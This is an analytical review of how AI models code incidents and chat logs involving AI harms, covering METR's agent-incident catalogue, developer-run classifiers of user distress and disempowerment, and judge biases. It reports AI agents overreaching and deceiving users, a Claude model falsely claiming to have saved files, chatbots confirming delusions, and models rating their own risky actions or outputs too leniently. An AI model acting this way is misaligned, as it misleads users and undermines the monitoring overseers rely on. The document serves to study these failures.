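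METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* already comes close to that approach. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions and rated each one separately for overreach and for deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. It is easier to judge whether routine monitoring would have caught an agent than whether the agent meant to deceive, and people with different views about machine minds could still agree on the first question. METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

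METR had the full transcripts for the 18 cases from its own tests. For many of the others, it had only a short public description, which it says makes those cases harder to grade.

### A Claude model scoring Claude

Claude Opus 4.6 scored every post that passed the screening, including posts about Claude, so any leniency towards its own developer would matter here. The scoring rules leave room for such leniency because they call for the lower score when a post is doubtful. A model could treat slightly more of the Claude posts as doubtful and still follow its instructions each time.

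Claude clearly didn't exempt itself, since it is the system that misbehaved in several of the published examples. In one, Opus 4.6 itself assured a user that it had saved files when it hadn't. But the list includes only incidents that passed the threshold, so it can't show whether Claude was more lenient with itself in cases that narrowly missed it. The number of Claude incidents can't settle this either, because Claude is popular with programmers, who post a lot on X.

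The 52 test posts could have been used to check directly whether Claude's scores, relative to the experts' consensus, are lower on average for posts about Claude than for posts about other systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't report this comparison, and it would have been rather weak. If 15 of the 52 posts had been about Claude, and the differences between Claude's scores and the consensus had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error would have been about 0.6 points either way. A bias of half a point could have gone unnoticed, and that is a large bias when three quarters of the incidents sit exactly on the threshold.

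The team reasonably dropped GPT-5.4 after the averaging test because it didn't improve agreement with the experts, but it could have been more useful here. If GPT-5.4 had rescored the same posts, the team could have checked whether the gap between the two models' scores was larger on posts about Claude or about ChatGPT than on other posts. The team would need to include posts that scored 3 or 4, since leniency would push cases below the threshold. A larger gap wouldn't show which model was biased, but the experts could use it to choose which posts to read.

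METR's catalogue has the same overlap. A Claude Opus 4.7 grader places each incident within its tier, and 21 of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes about its new models. Seven of those are from the card for Opus 4.7. The tiers at least limit how far a lenient grader could move an incident.

### Who made amends and who was at fault

People who agree on what an AI system did may still disagree about who should be held responsible. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, come closest to testing whether a model can code responsibility from incident reports. They had GPT-4 Turbo read 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and record which reparative actions, such as an apology, a fine or a refund, followed once the harm became public, and who took them.

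Three people coded a sample of 200 incidents for comparison. They agreed with each other on 93% of the actions and 90% of the "stakeholders" (the groups that took the actions). GPT-4 Turbo matched their labels on 87% of the actions and 79% of the stakeholders. If anything, comparing the model with settled labels favors the model. The percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

The 79% is the model's accuracy in identifying stakeholders, not in assigning responsibility. A stakeholder here is whoever did something about the harm, which might be a regulator, a newspaper or the victims themselves. When a regulator fines a company, the regulator is the stakeholder. Reports usually state outright who acted, yet GPT-4 Turbo still got about one label in five wrong. A current model would probably do better, but judging fault would also be harder, because the reports often contradict each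 other about it.

The codebook does have coders assign responsibility when they use the label "perpetrators' communication", without requiring them to justify it. To use this label, a coder must already have decided who the perpetrator is, and in practice that will often be the company named in the headline. It is the most common action, recorded in 51% of the incidents, while only 6% mention compensation and only 4% led a company to discontinue a product or feature.

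A healthcare experiment tested judgements of responsibility more directly, though the people under judgement were patients. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models a set of scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney. One of them has smoked, drunk heavily, used drugs or eaten badly. Counting versions with and without extended reasoning, there were 19 model configurations, which the team compared with people from an earlier study:

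| Question about the patient | Scale | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the unhealthy behaviour? | 1–5 | 4.43 | 4.42 |
| Responsible for the kidney disease? | 1–5 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Responsible for not getting the kidney? | 1–5 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| At fault for not getting the kidney? | 1–7 | 2.90 | 4.84 |

The models judged responsibility much as people did, and the answers from models that used extended reasoning were statistically indistinguishable from people's on all three responsibility questions. But on fault, people leaned towards yes and the models towards no. The models also usually didn't act on their judgements when choosing which patient should get a kidney. About two thirds of people chose the patient with the healthier history, while the models chose at random 83% of the time and rated a decision based on past behaviour as unfair.

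The word "fault" doesn't explain the whole difference. The fault question came from a separate set of scenarios, in which the patient had already given up the habit and sometimes couldn't have known it was dangerous. Whether the patient knew the risk affected the models' fault ratings far more than people's. The models' average rating was 3.82 when the patient knew and 1.45 when the patient couldn't have known, whereas people's ratings varied by only 0.61 across the same conditions. In these scenarios the models also rated patients less responsible for the disease itself (3.89 against 5.17 on the seven-point scale).

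The wording of a codebook therefore matters, because a model could answer "Who was responsible?" quite differently from "Who was at fault?" In some scenarios, somebody had wrongly told the patient that the habit was safe. The models then excused the patient almost as much as if the information hadn't existed, and it made little difference whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI agent. In a case like the bromide poisoning, a model coder with the same tendency would be lenient toward a man who had followed a chatbot's suggestion. Hosseini and colleagues didn't ask how much blame the adviser deserved, so their results don't show whether a model would shift the blame to the chatbot's developer or assign less blame overall.

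### Whom people blame

When models and people disagree about fault, the people aren't necessarily right, because human judgements of AI harms depend heavily on how the story is told. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how far each had caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI system 80.4 and the user 42.2. Participants also judged the system more blameworthy than the user and better able to foresee the outcome.

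In later experiments with new participants, Carro and Lagnado changed who decided what:

| Scenario | AI as cause | Human as cause |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, AI carries it out | 62 | 82 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 80 | 51 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 78 | 48 |
| AI orders the hack, person carries it out | 56 | 84 |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | about 26 | about 92 |

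Part of this pattern is easy to defend, since whoever chose the crime gets more of the blame. But participants didn't treat people and machines equally. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, participants considered the human the greater cause in either role. They also gave a higher rating to a person who decided to hack after a vague request for money than to an AI system that did the same.

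The number of parties in the story also affected the ratings. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, even though the user's actions were the same. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100, so participants didn't have to lower the user's rating to make room for another component. Adding the company that developed the system also lowered the user's ratings, but barely changed the AI system's. A news report that describes a product's components in detail may therefore make its user look less responsible than a report that just says "the AI".

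The participants were members of the public who read short fictional stories, and trained coders with written rules may be less easily swayed. Still, a model that agrees closely with human labels could also reproduce their inconsistencies.

The answer options also matter. MIT's causal taxonomy lets a coder name "AI" as the cause of a harm, but a court can't hold an AI system liable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the blame when that option is removed. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault for an accidental harm among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. Participants gave it some of the fault in 37% of judgements about lost business data, but in fewer than 10% of those about a weight-loss plan.

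The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three jurors had started from the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. Their second answers were quite different:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% |
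| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first juror transferred the system's whole share to the company. The second spread it in proportion to the existing shares. The third blamed the company less than before and more than doubled the victim's share. If the company should take on all of its system's fault, some of that blame wrongly went to the victim or the user in 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI. If a proportional split is acceptable, the figure is 27%. The experiment can't show which standard is right, because that is a legal and moral question. But if a record removed "AI" from its list of causes, some of the cases attributed to AI would probably be coded as user error rather than corporate responsibility.

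Nguyen and colleagues also found a more stable basis for coding. Before dividing the fault, jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. These answers predicted the order of blame quite well but the amounts poorly. When one party had more of these factors against it than another, it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when shares were shuffled at random. Two parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance.

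Researchers could put these factual questions about each party in a codebook and publish the model's answers, without asking it to name a single culprit. For the bromide poisoning, the answers would record that the man chose to take the salt, that the chatbot's advice reportedly contributed, and that OpenAI could have added a health warning. They would not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to add one, but they would show readers that the disagreement was about that duty.

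## Conversation logs coded by the developer's own model

Nobody who coded the bromide poisoning had seen the man's conversation with ChatGPT. Coders often lack the conversation when a harm begins in a private chat, and most such harms probably never reach a newspaper. Usually only the developer can read conversations from all its users, and it often has its own models code them. It then publishes rates, such as the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent, which other people use in their own work.

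### From private chats to a published rate

The measurement usually has four steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample. *Clio*, Anthropic's system for studying chats without people reading them, has used two methods, according to *Clio* (2024). One picks conversations directly, so each has the same chance. The other picks individual replies and then looks up the conversations they came from, which makes a conversation with 200 replies about 40 times as likely to be chosen as one with five. A harm that develops over long conversations will look more common under the second method.
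2. A model codes the sample. Often a cheap model discards irrelevant chats and a stronger one applies the codebook to the rest.
3. People label a small set of chats, and the developer compares their labels with the model's.
4. The developer publishes the share of conversations, messages or users that the model flagged.

These harms are rare, so small errors in step 2 can change the measured rate a lot. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. The measured rate will be 0.22%, and 45% of the people it flags won't be at risk.

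### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The best-known rates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gave these initial estimates in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

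Mengesha and colleagues use a figure of 850 million weekly users for December 2025, and 0.15% of that is about 1.3 million people a week. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the one for messages also counts implicit signs.

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. But it doesn't report how many of its flags are correct or how many cases it misses, so a reader can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

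OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, and calls this reliability "fair". However, they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not which users belonged in the 0.15%. The percentages also include agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians considered half the responses undesirable, and 0.09 to 0.28 if they considered only a fifth undesirable.

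The same post reports that ChatGPT was improving. On difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grader rated 91% of responses from the October version of GPT-5 as compliant with its rules, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version than from the older GPT-4o.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

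Anthropic has published much more about its method. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might leave users with false beliefs, make their moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. They call all three "disempowerment potential", rather than disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user really valued or did next.

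The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded all but 110,233, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of potential in those as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was distortion of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that intelligence agencies were following them. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

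One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales as a human check, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as this person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Two coders choosing at random on a four-level scale would be within one level 62.5% of the time, so the 96% figure is less impressive than it looks. It also includes cases where one coder chose "moderate" and the other "severe", although the headline rate counts only severe cases.

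The test was also too small to check a rate this low. The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated one in 200 of the screened conversations as severe, these errors would account for about 550 of the 1,140, and a test on 50 conversations would have a 78% chance of containing no such error. The 50 conversations also came from a different source. Users had given each of them a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the team deliberately included extra severe cases. No person read the raw text of the 1.5 million conversations behind the published rates.

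Haiku 4.5 was tested separately on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. It discarded 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 had labeled as containing a moderate or severe problem or risk factor, so a problem that both Claude models missed would not count as an error.

The study found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors by the classifier, which the team had adjusted until it agreed with them on a handful of examples. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates. When they examined summaries of the flagged chats, they found that the classifier meant to detect users who treated Claude as an authority had also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

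Anthropic's results weren't especially flattering to the company. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Users also gave conversations with these problems a thumbs up more often than average. The team applied the same classification system to every month, so a change of coder can't explain the rise, but a change in who gives feedback could. But all the conversations were with Claude, so the study can't show whether Opus 4.5 would have judged another developer's chatbot more harshly, as self-attribution bias would predict.

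### Logs that users donated

Researchers outside the AI companies can study chats if users share them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. One came to believe he could travel faster than light, and another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and corroborated the events. The logs contained 391,562 messages. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

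Google's Gemini 3 Flash coded every message against 28 categories. Its labels agreed with the majority view of three human raters at a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the humans. Moore and colleagues call this comparable, but a majority label is easier to match than a single rater's, so Gemini was probably a weaker coder than this comparison makes it look.

Gemini's main fault was flagging too much. Half of the 560 test items were random messages. Gemini flagged 49 of those 280 and the human majority flagged 25, so an uncorrected rate would have been about twice the human one. How much this matters depends on the category:

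| Category | Gemini's flags in the test | Confirmed by the human majority | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 14 | 13 | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 13 | 4 | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 10 | 8 | 69 messages, all checked by people |
| Chatbot facilitates self-harm | 10 | 3 | 9.9% of cases after suicidal messages |

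The sentience figure looks reliable, but the one for grand significance could be far too high. Even the human raters' agreement on that category was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.17).

Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts. Without this check, the count of violent messages would have been 62% too high. But they didn't check the chatbot's replies in the same way, and the study's most alarming findings come from those replies. The paper gives the share of violent messages that the chatbot encouraged as 17% in one passage and 33.3% in another. In the test, people confirmed only three of Gemini's ten flags for facilitating violence.

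This study can't estimate how common delusional spirals are, because the participants volunteered and the team excluded logs that showed no delusions. Its advantage over the companies' studies is that the team read the logs, knew something about what had happened to the people, and published the error rate for each category. OpenAI and Google provided free use of their models, and OpenAI also made a gift, so the study wasn't entirely separate from the industry.

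### From 0.15% to "mitigating"

OpenAI's figures have already led to a conclusion about policy. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't tell from incident counts whether chatbots were becoming safer for Americans who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so they built a separate estimate from three quantities:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| US chatbot users per week | 34 million in January 2024, rising to 243 million in December 2025 | Published user numbers and web traffic |
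| Share of users with a relevant conversation each week | 0.15% throughout | OpenAI's classifier |
| Share of those conversations with an undesired response | 60% until July 2025, then 20%, then 8% from October | Estimated from OpenAI's results on difficult test conversations |

Multiplying the first two factors gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Multiplying by the third gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by about 70%, while the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%.

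Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", which in their scheme suggests that existing safeguards are working and that regulators should keep watching. If harm per use had risen too, they would have called it "escalating", which in their scheme means that an urgent response and possibly regulation are needed. They ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of about two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The probability was 58.6% for "mitigating" and 9.8% for "escalating", and the remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable.

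Two of the three quantities depend on OpenAI's own coding, but they affect the conclusion differently. The 0.15% appears in both the number of harmful conversations and the number of relevant ones, so it cancels out when the first is divided by the second to get harm per use. If OpenAI's classifier missed half of all at-risk users in both years, correcting for this would double the totals but leave the label the same.

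The 0.15% does matter for the claim that total harm is rising. OpenAI measured it once, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years. If the true share had been 0.25% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, total harm would have been flat. Measuring the share separately each year wouldn't necessarily solve this. If a classifier caught 50% of at-risk users one year and 75% the next, the published rate would rise by half even if the users hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones for this kind of reason.

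The fall in harm per use depends entirely on the share of undesired responses. Suppose the grading caught 90% of the bad responses in 2024 and raised no false alarms. The true shares would then depend on how many it caught in 2025:

| Bad responses caught in 2025 | True share in 2024 | True share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 70% | 67% | 48% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% |

The improvement disappears if the grading caught bad responses in 2025 at only about 56% of the 2024 rate. This could happen even with an identical grader, because the answers it grades have changed. OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach its models how to respond and to measure how well they do. A newer model may have learned to avoid the faults the guides describe but not others, which would be harder for the grader to catch.

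The clinicians' ratings suggest a smaller improvement. Applying their 52% reduction to GPT-4o's 60% gives 29% for the October version, rather than 8%. If 29% also held for August and September, the average for 2025 would be about 42% and total harm about 5 million conversations. Harm per use would still have fallen, but this is only a rough check because the clinicians may have rated a different mix of cases.

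The estimate has other weaknesses. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Its definition of an undesired response may also cover more than encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's rates to every other company's chatbot because Google, the next largest provider, had published no comparable figure.

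Chatbots could also respond worse in the conversations a classifier misses than in those it detects. Moore and colleagues note that people use many euphemisms for suicide. A chatbot that doesn't recognise a euphemism will probably respond badly, and a classifier built on a similar model may not recognise it either. The conversation would then be missing from both the relevant cases and the harmful ones, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

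### Privacy and outside checking

Privacy is a good reason for developers to code their own logs. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and few would want a stranger to read those conversations, even for research. Removing names may not protect them, because the remaining text can reveal who they are. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) investigates this risk by having models predict people's demographic traits from their ChatGPT conversations. Moore and colleagues replaced the identifying details in their donated logs but still decided not to release the logs in full.

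Scale is another reason, since a person reading one conversation a minute would need about 12 years of full-time work to read Anthropic's sample. Developers can also draw a random sample from all their users, which nobody else can do, and they know which model produced each reply. Moore and colleagues couldn't determine the model for nine of their 19 participants.

These are strong arguments for having a model do most of the coding inside the company, but weaker ones for letting only the company check the results. The developer writes the definitions, sets the threshold, chooses the model and decides whether to publish, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers through secure repositories, and to publish safety results whatever they show. Sharma and colleagues allowed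 some outside scrutiny by releasing their prompts and codebook. Other researchers can use these on chats they have permission to read, but they can't verify the 0.076% figure.

Checking for missed cases intrudes on privacy much more than checking for false alarms. To find false alarms, reviewers need to read only what the classifier flagged, which for suicidal and violent thoughts in the donated logs was 214 messages. To find missed cases, they have to read chats it did not flag. If the classifier misses one at-risk user in every 2,000 people, reviewers sampling at random would have to read the conversations of about 100,000 people to find 50 missed users, and almost all of those people would have shown no sign of risk. Reviewers could read far fewer conversations by focusing on chats that scored just below the threshold, but they would then be unlikely to find people whose euphemisms the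 classifier had missed completely.

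## Whether models go easy on harm caused by models

A model that codes harms involving its own developer's chatbots might be lenient, and even a very high kappa wouldn't rule this out.

Suppose a record contains 500 incidents from Developer A and 500 from Developer B, and experts rate 10% of each developer's incidents as severe. A model coder raises no false alarms, but it misses 30% of A's severe incidents and only 10% of B's. It disagrees with the experts on 20 of the 1,000 incidents, and its kappa is 0.88, which counts as "almost perfect". But the published record lists 7% of A's incidents as severe, compared with 9% of B's. A coder that missed 20% of both developers' severe incidents would have the same kappa, but it would rate 8% of each developer's incidents as severe.

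Calculating kappa separately for each developer would help a little, since it would be 0.81 for A and 0.94 for B. But both figures still count as "almost perfect", and a gap between two kappas doesn't show whether the coder was too mild or too harsh. Comparing miss rates would show this, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 10%, researchers would need about 62 severe incidents from each developer, and in this example each has only 50.

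A more direct test keeps the harm the same and changes who caused it or who is judging it. Leniency could come from any of four biases, which need different tests:

| Possible bias | Leniency towards | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | An action that the conversation presents as the coder's own | Show the same action as the coder's own work and as a user's input |
| Self-preference | Text that the same model wrote | Compare the model's rating of its own text with other raters' ratings of that text |
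| Preference for the developer | The company's other models, or the company itself | Have models from several companies rate the same text, or change the company's name in a report |
| Preference for AI systems | AI systems as opposed to people | Replace the AI system with a person in the same report |

### Rating one's own action

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code changes and other actions on a computer, such as handling emails. In some trials, the user presented an action for review in a new conversation. In others, the same action appeared as the model's own work, and the model rated it in the same response or in its next turn.

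The models generally gave more favourable ratings to actions presented as their own. For one set of code changes, the researchers could check the ratings against whether each change passed the project's tests. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. When the model rated the code in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, which means it ranked the incorrect change higher in about 1 pair in 100. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in a later turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response, or about 8 and 11 wrongly ranked pairs in 100.

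When code appeared as a model's own work, the model's ratings rose more for incorrect code than for correct code. A stricter threshold would fix the problem if every rating rose by the same amount, but the ratings of bad cases moved closer to those of good ones, which makes harms harder to record reliably. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure code change when it appeared as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just disclosed them itself. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

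Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Average ratings stayed within about half a point on a 10-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, to another model or to nobody. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when the researchers placed another model's work in the rater's own turn. It was strongest when the model had produced the action and the conversation presented it as the model's own. When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code, the bias showed no consistent change.

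An agent that finishes a task and then reports, in the same conversation, whether anything went wrong is therefore at risk of self-attribution bias. If it has deleted a user's files, its incident report may be too mild. Developers have a reason to ask for reports this way, because reusing earlier processing saves money. They could easily miss the bias if they test the agent on a fixed set of examples from other sources. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's code, for example, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in every format.

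A model that reads a news story is much closer to the unbiased condition, even if the story is about that same model. This applies to the OECD's monitor and MIT's tracker. It probably also applies to a developer's model that codes finished chat logs, provided the software presents each log as a document to review and not as the model's own earlier turns. However, the experiments used short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues had few chances to study seriously harmful actions that arose naturally, so the size of the bias in long working sessions is unknown.

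### Rating one's own writing

Even in a new conversation, a chat log is full of the chatbot's writing, and news stories often quote it too. Most research on self-preference is about the quality of answers, not harm. Its main difficulty is that a model may be right to rank its own answers first.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by using human ratings as a reference. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, and three trained people scored each answer as well. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores, with a further adjustment for the quality being rated, such as completeness:

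judge's score = judge's general leniency + slope × human score + self-preference (if the answer is its own) + family preference (if a related model wrote it)

In the paper's example, the slope is 0.8 and self-preference is 0.25. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own. Without the human scores, a judge whose answers were worse than average could look fair, because its bias would offset their lower quality.

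The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers more highly than the human scores justified. Judges from both families also favoured answers by related models. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The biases were small, but the scores were so close together that a bias of 0.02 was as large as the gap between two leading models. All nine models are now old, so the method is more useful today than the estimates.

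The method depends on the quality of its reference scores, and the human raters in this study agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28). If a judge scores its own answer higher because of a real strength that the raters overlooked, the equation counts the difference as bias. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models, which is reassuring. Applying the method to incident severity would raise the same problem, because experts disagree about severity too.

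*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested current models for self-preference without using human scores. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher, on average, than the other seven models ranked them. The average difference was 1.22 positions, ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

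Other ways of measuring self-preference gave very different impressions of the same judges:

| Judge | Positions by which it ranked its answer above the others' ranking | Its score for its answer minus the others' score (0–5 scale) | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
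| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra looks harsh on itself judging by its scores, yet it ranked its own answers well above where the others put them. It may simply mark everyone strictly. This matters for incident records because codebooks use scores, not rankings. A strict coder could rate its own developer's incidents as severely as other coders do and still be more lenient on them than on other developers' incidents.

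The rankings can also understate a judge's bias towards its own answers when other judges rank those answers highly. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so Opus could favour itself by only about one position. It favoured itself by 0.97 positions, which is close to that maximum, so the table doesn't show that Claude is less biased than GPT.

Hiding the models' names would leave most of this bias in place. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so the judges seem to respond to something in the text itself. The study can't yet show who was right, because the doctors' review of the answers is unfinished. A model might rank its own answer higher because it understands that answer better than the other models do, although it would be surprising if all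 eight were right about their own answers.

### Rating a relative's writing

Self-preference is hard to separate from family preference if judges rate both their own answers and those of other models in their family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Who Judges Matters* by never letting a judge rate its own text. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 judgements, each time choosing the better of two answers.

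How much more often a judge supports its own family's answers than other answers is a poor measure of bias, because it mostly reflects the quality of the answers. Across the four families, this gap had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality. Qwen's answers were the best, and its judge looked heavily biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points. Yi's answers were the worst, and its judge looked almost perfectly fair.

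The researchers therefore kept the answers the same and compared the judges. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families scored 7.6 points higher with the judge from their own family, so the apparent difference between them disappeared. The average gain across the four families was 6.7 points.

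Comparing how many severe incidents a Claude coder finds for Anthropic and for OpenAI also can't show whether it rates Anthropic's incidents more leniently, since one company's incidents may be worse. To test for this, another developer's model has to code the same incidents, as GPT-5.4 could have done with the posts on X.

Familiarity may explain part of family preference. On average, each word or word fragment in a relative's answer was about twice as predictable to a judge as one in an unrelated model's answer. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the estimated effect of being related shrank by 61%. They warn that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. If it is, coding harms from chat logs should be more prone to this bias than coding them from a journalist's paraphrase of what the chatbot wrote.

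The judges were older open-weight models, and in 55% of cases a judge picked a different winner when the two answers appeared in the opposite order. The researchers averaged over both orders, which cancels a preference for whichever answer comes first but also hides some real family preference.

### Safety ratings

A model that prefers its own prose won't necessarily excuse its own harmful behaviour. Two studies of chatbot safety offer more direct evidence, but at first sight neither found a clear pattern.

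*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded the responses, including their own. The panel agreed with parents (kappa 0.55) about as well as parents agreed with each other (0.52). The researchers compared the failure rates from each judge and found no strong sign of self-preference.

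Raw failure rates can hide it, though. A strict judge may flag its own model's responses more often than a lenient outsider does and still go easier on them than on other models' responses. The researchers went on to fit an equation that separates these effects:

log odds of "unacceptable" = judge's strictness + response model's tendency to fail − 0.35 (if judge and response are from the same family)

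The last term means that the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the judge was related to the model it was grading. If unrelated judges of equal strictness would flag 30% of a model's responses, a related judge would flag about 23%. With 7,489 judgements, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. However, the equation covered only five response models, and the only related pairs were judges grading their own model's responses. The result is therefore evidence of self-preference, but little evidence of how judges treat other related models.

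Krishna-Kumar and colleagues point out that the leniency hardly affects the ranking of the models. This is true for their benchmark, where failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 58.0%, but the leniency would matter more where developers' rates are closer together. If a coder applied the same leniency to a developer whose incidents were 10% severe, the recorded share would be about 7%, as it was for Developer A.

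This kind of leniency can come from training rather than loyalty. Suppose a developer trains its model to treat a certain reply as acceptable, such as refusing a dangerous request and then offering a supposedly safer alternative. The model will tend both to give that reply and to approve of it when grading. A model from another company may have learned a stricter rule. The equation used no human ratings, so it can't show which model's grades were closer to what parents would say. For a published record, the source of the difference matters less than its effect, which is that a developer's standards shape both the behaviour and the grade.

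The other study, *MHSafeEval*, tested AI counsellors. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the counsellors' replies were harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged the same replies. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5. The paper argues that self-preference would have produced higher agreement on the OpenAI counsellor, and treats the lack of this difference as evidence against self-preference.

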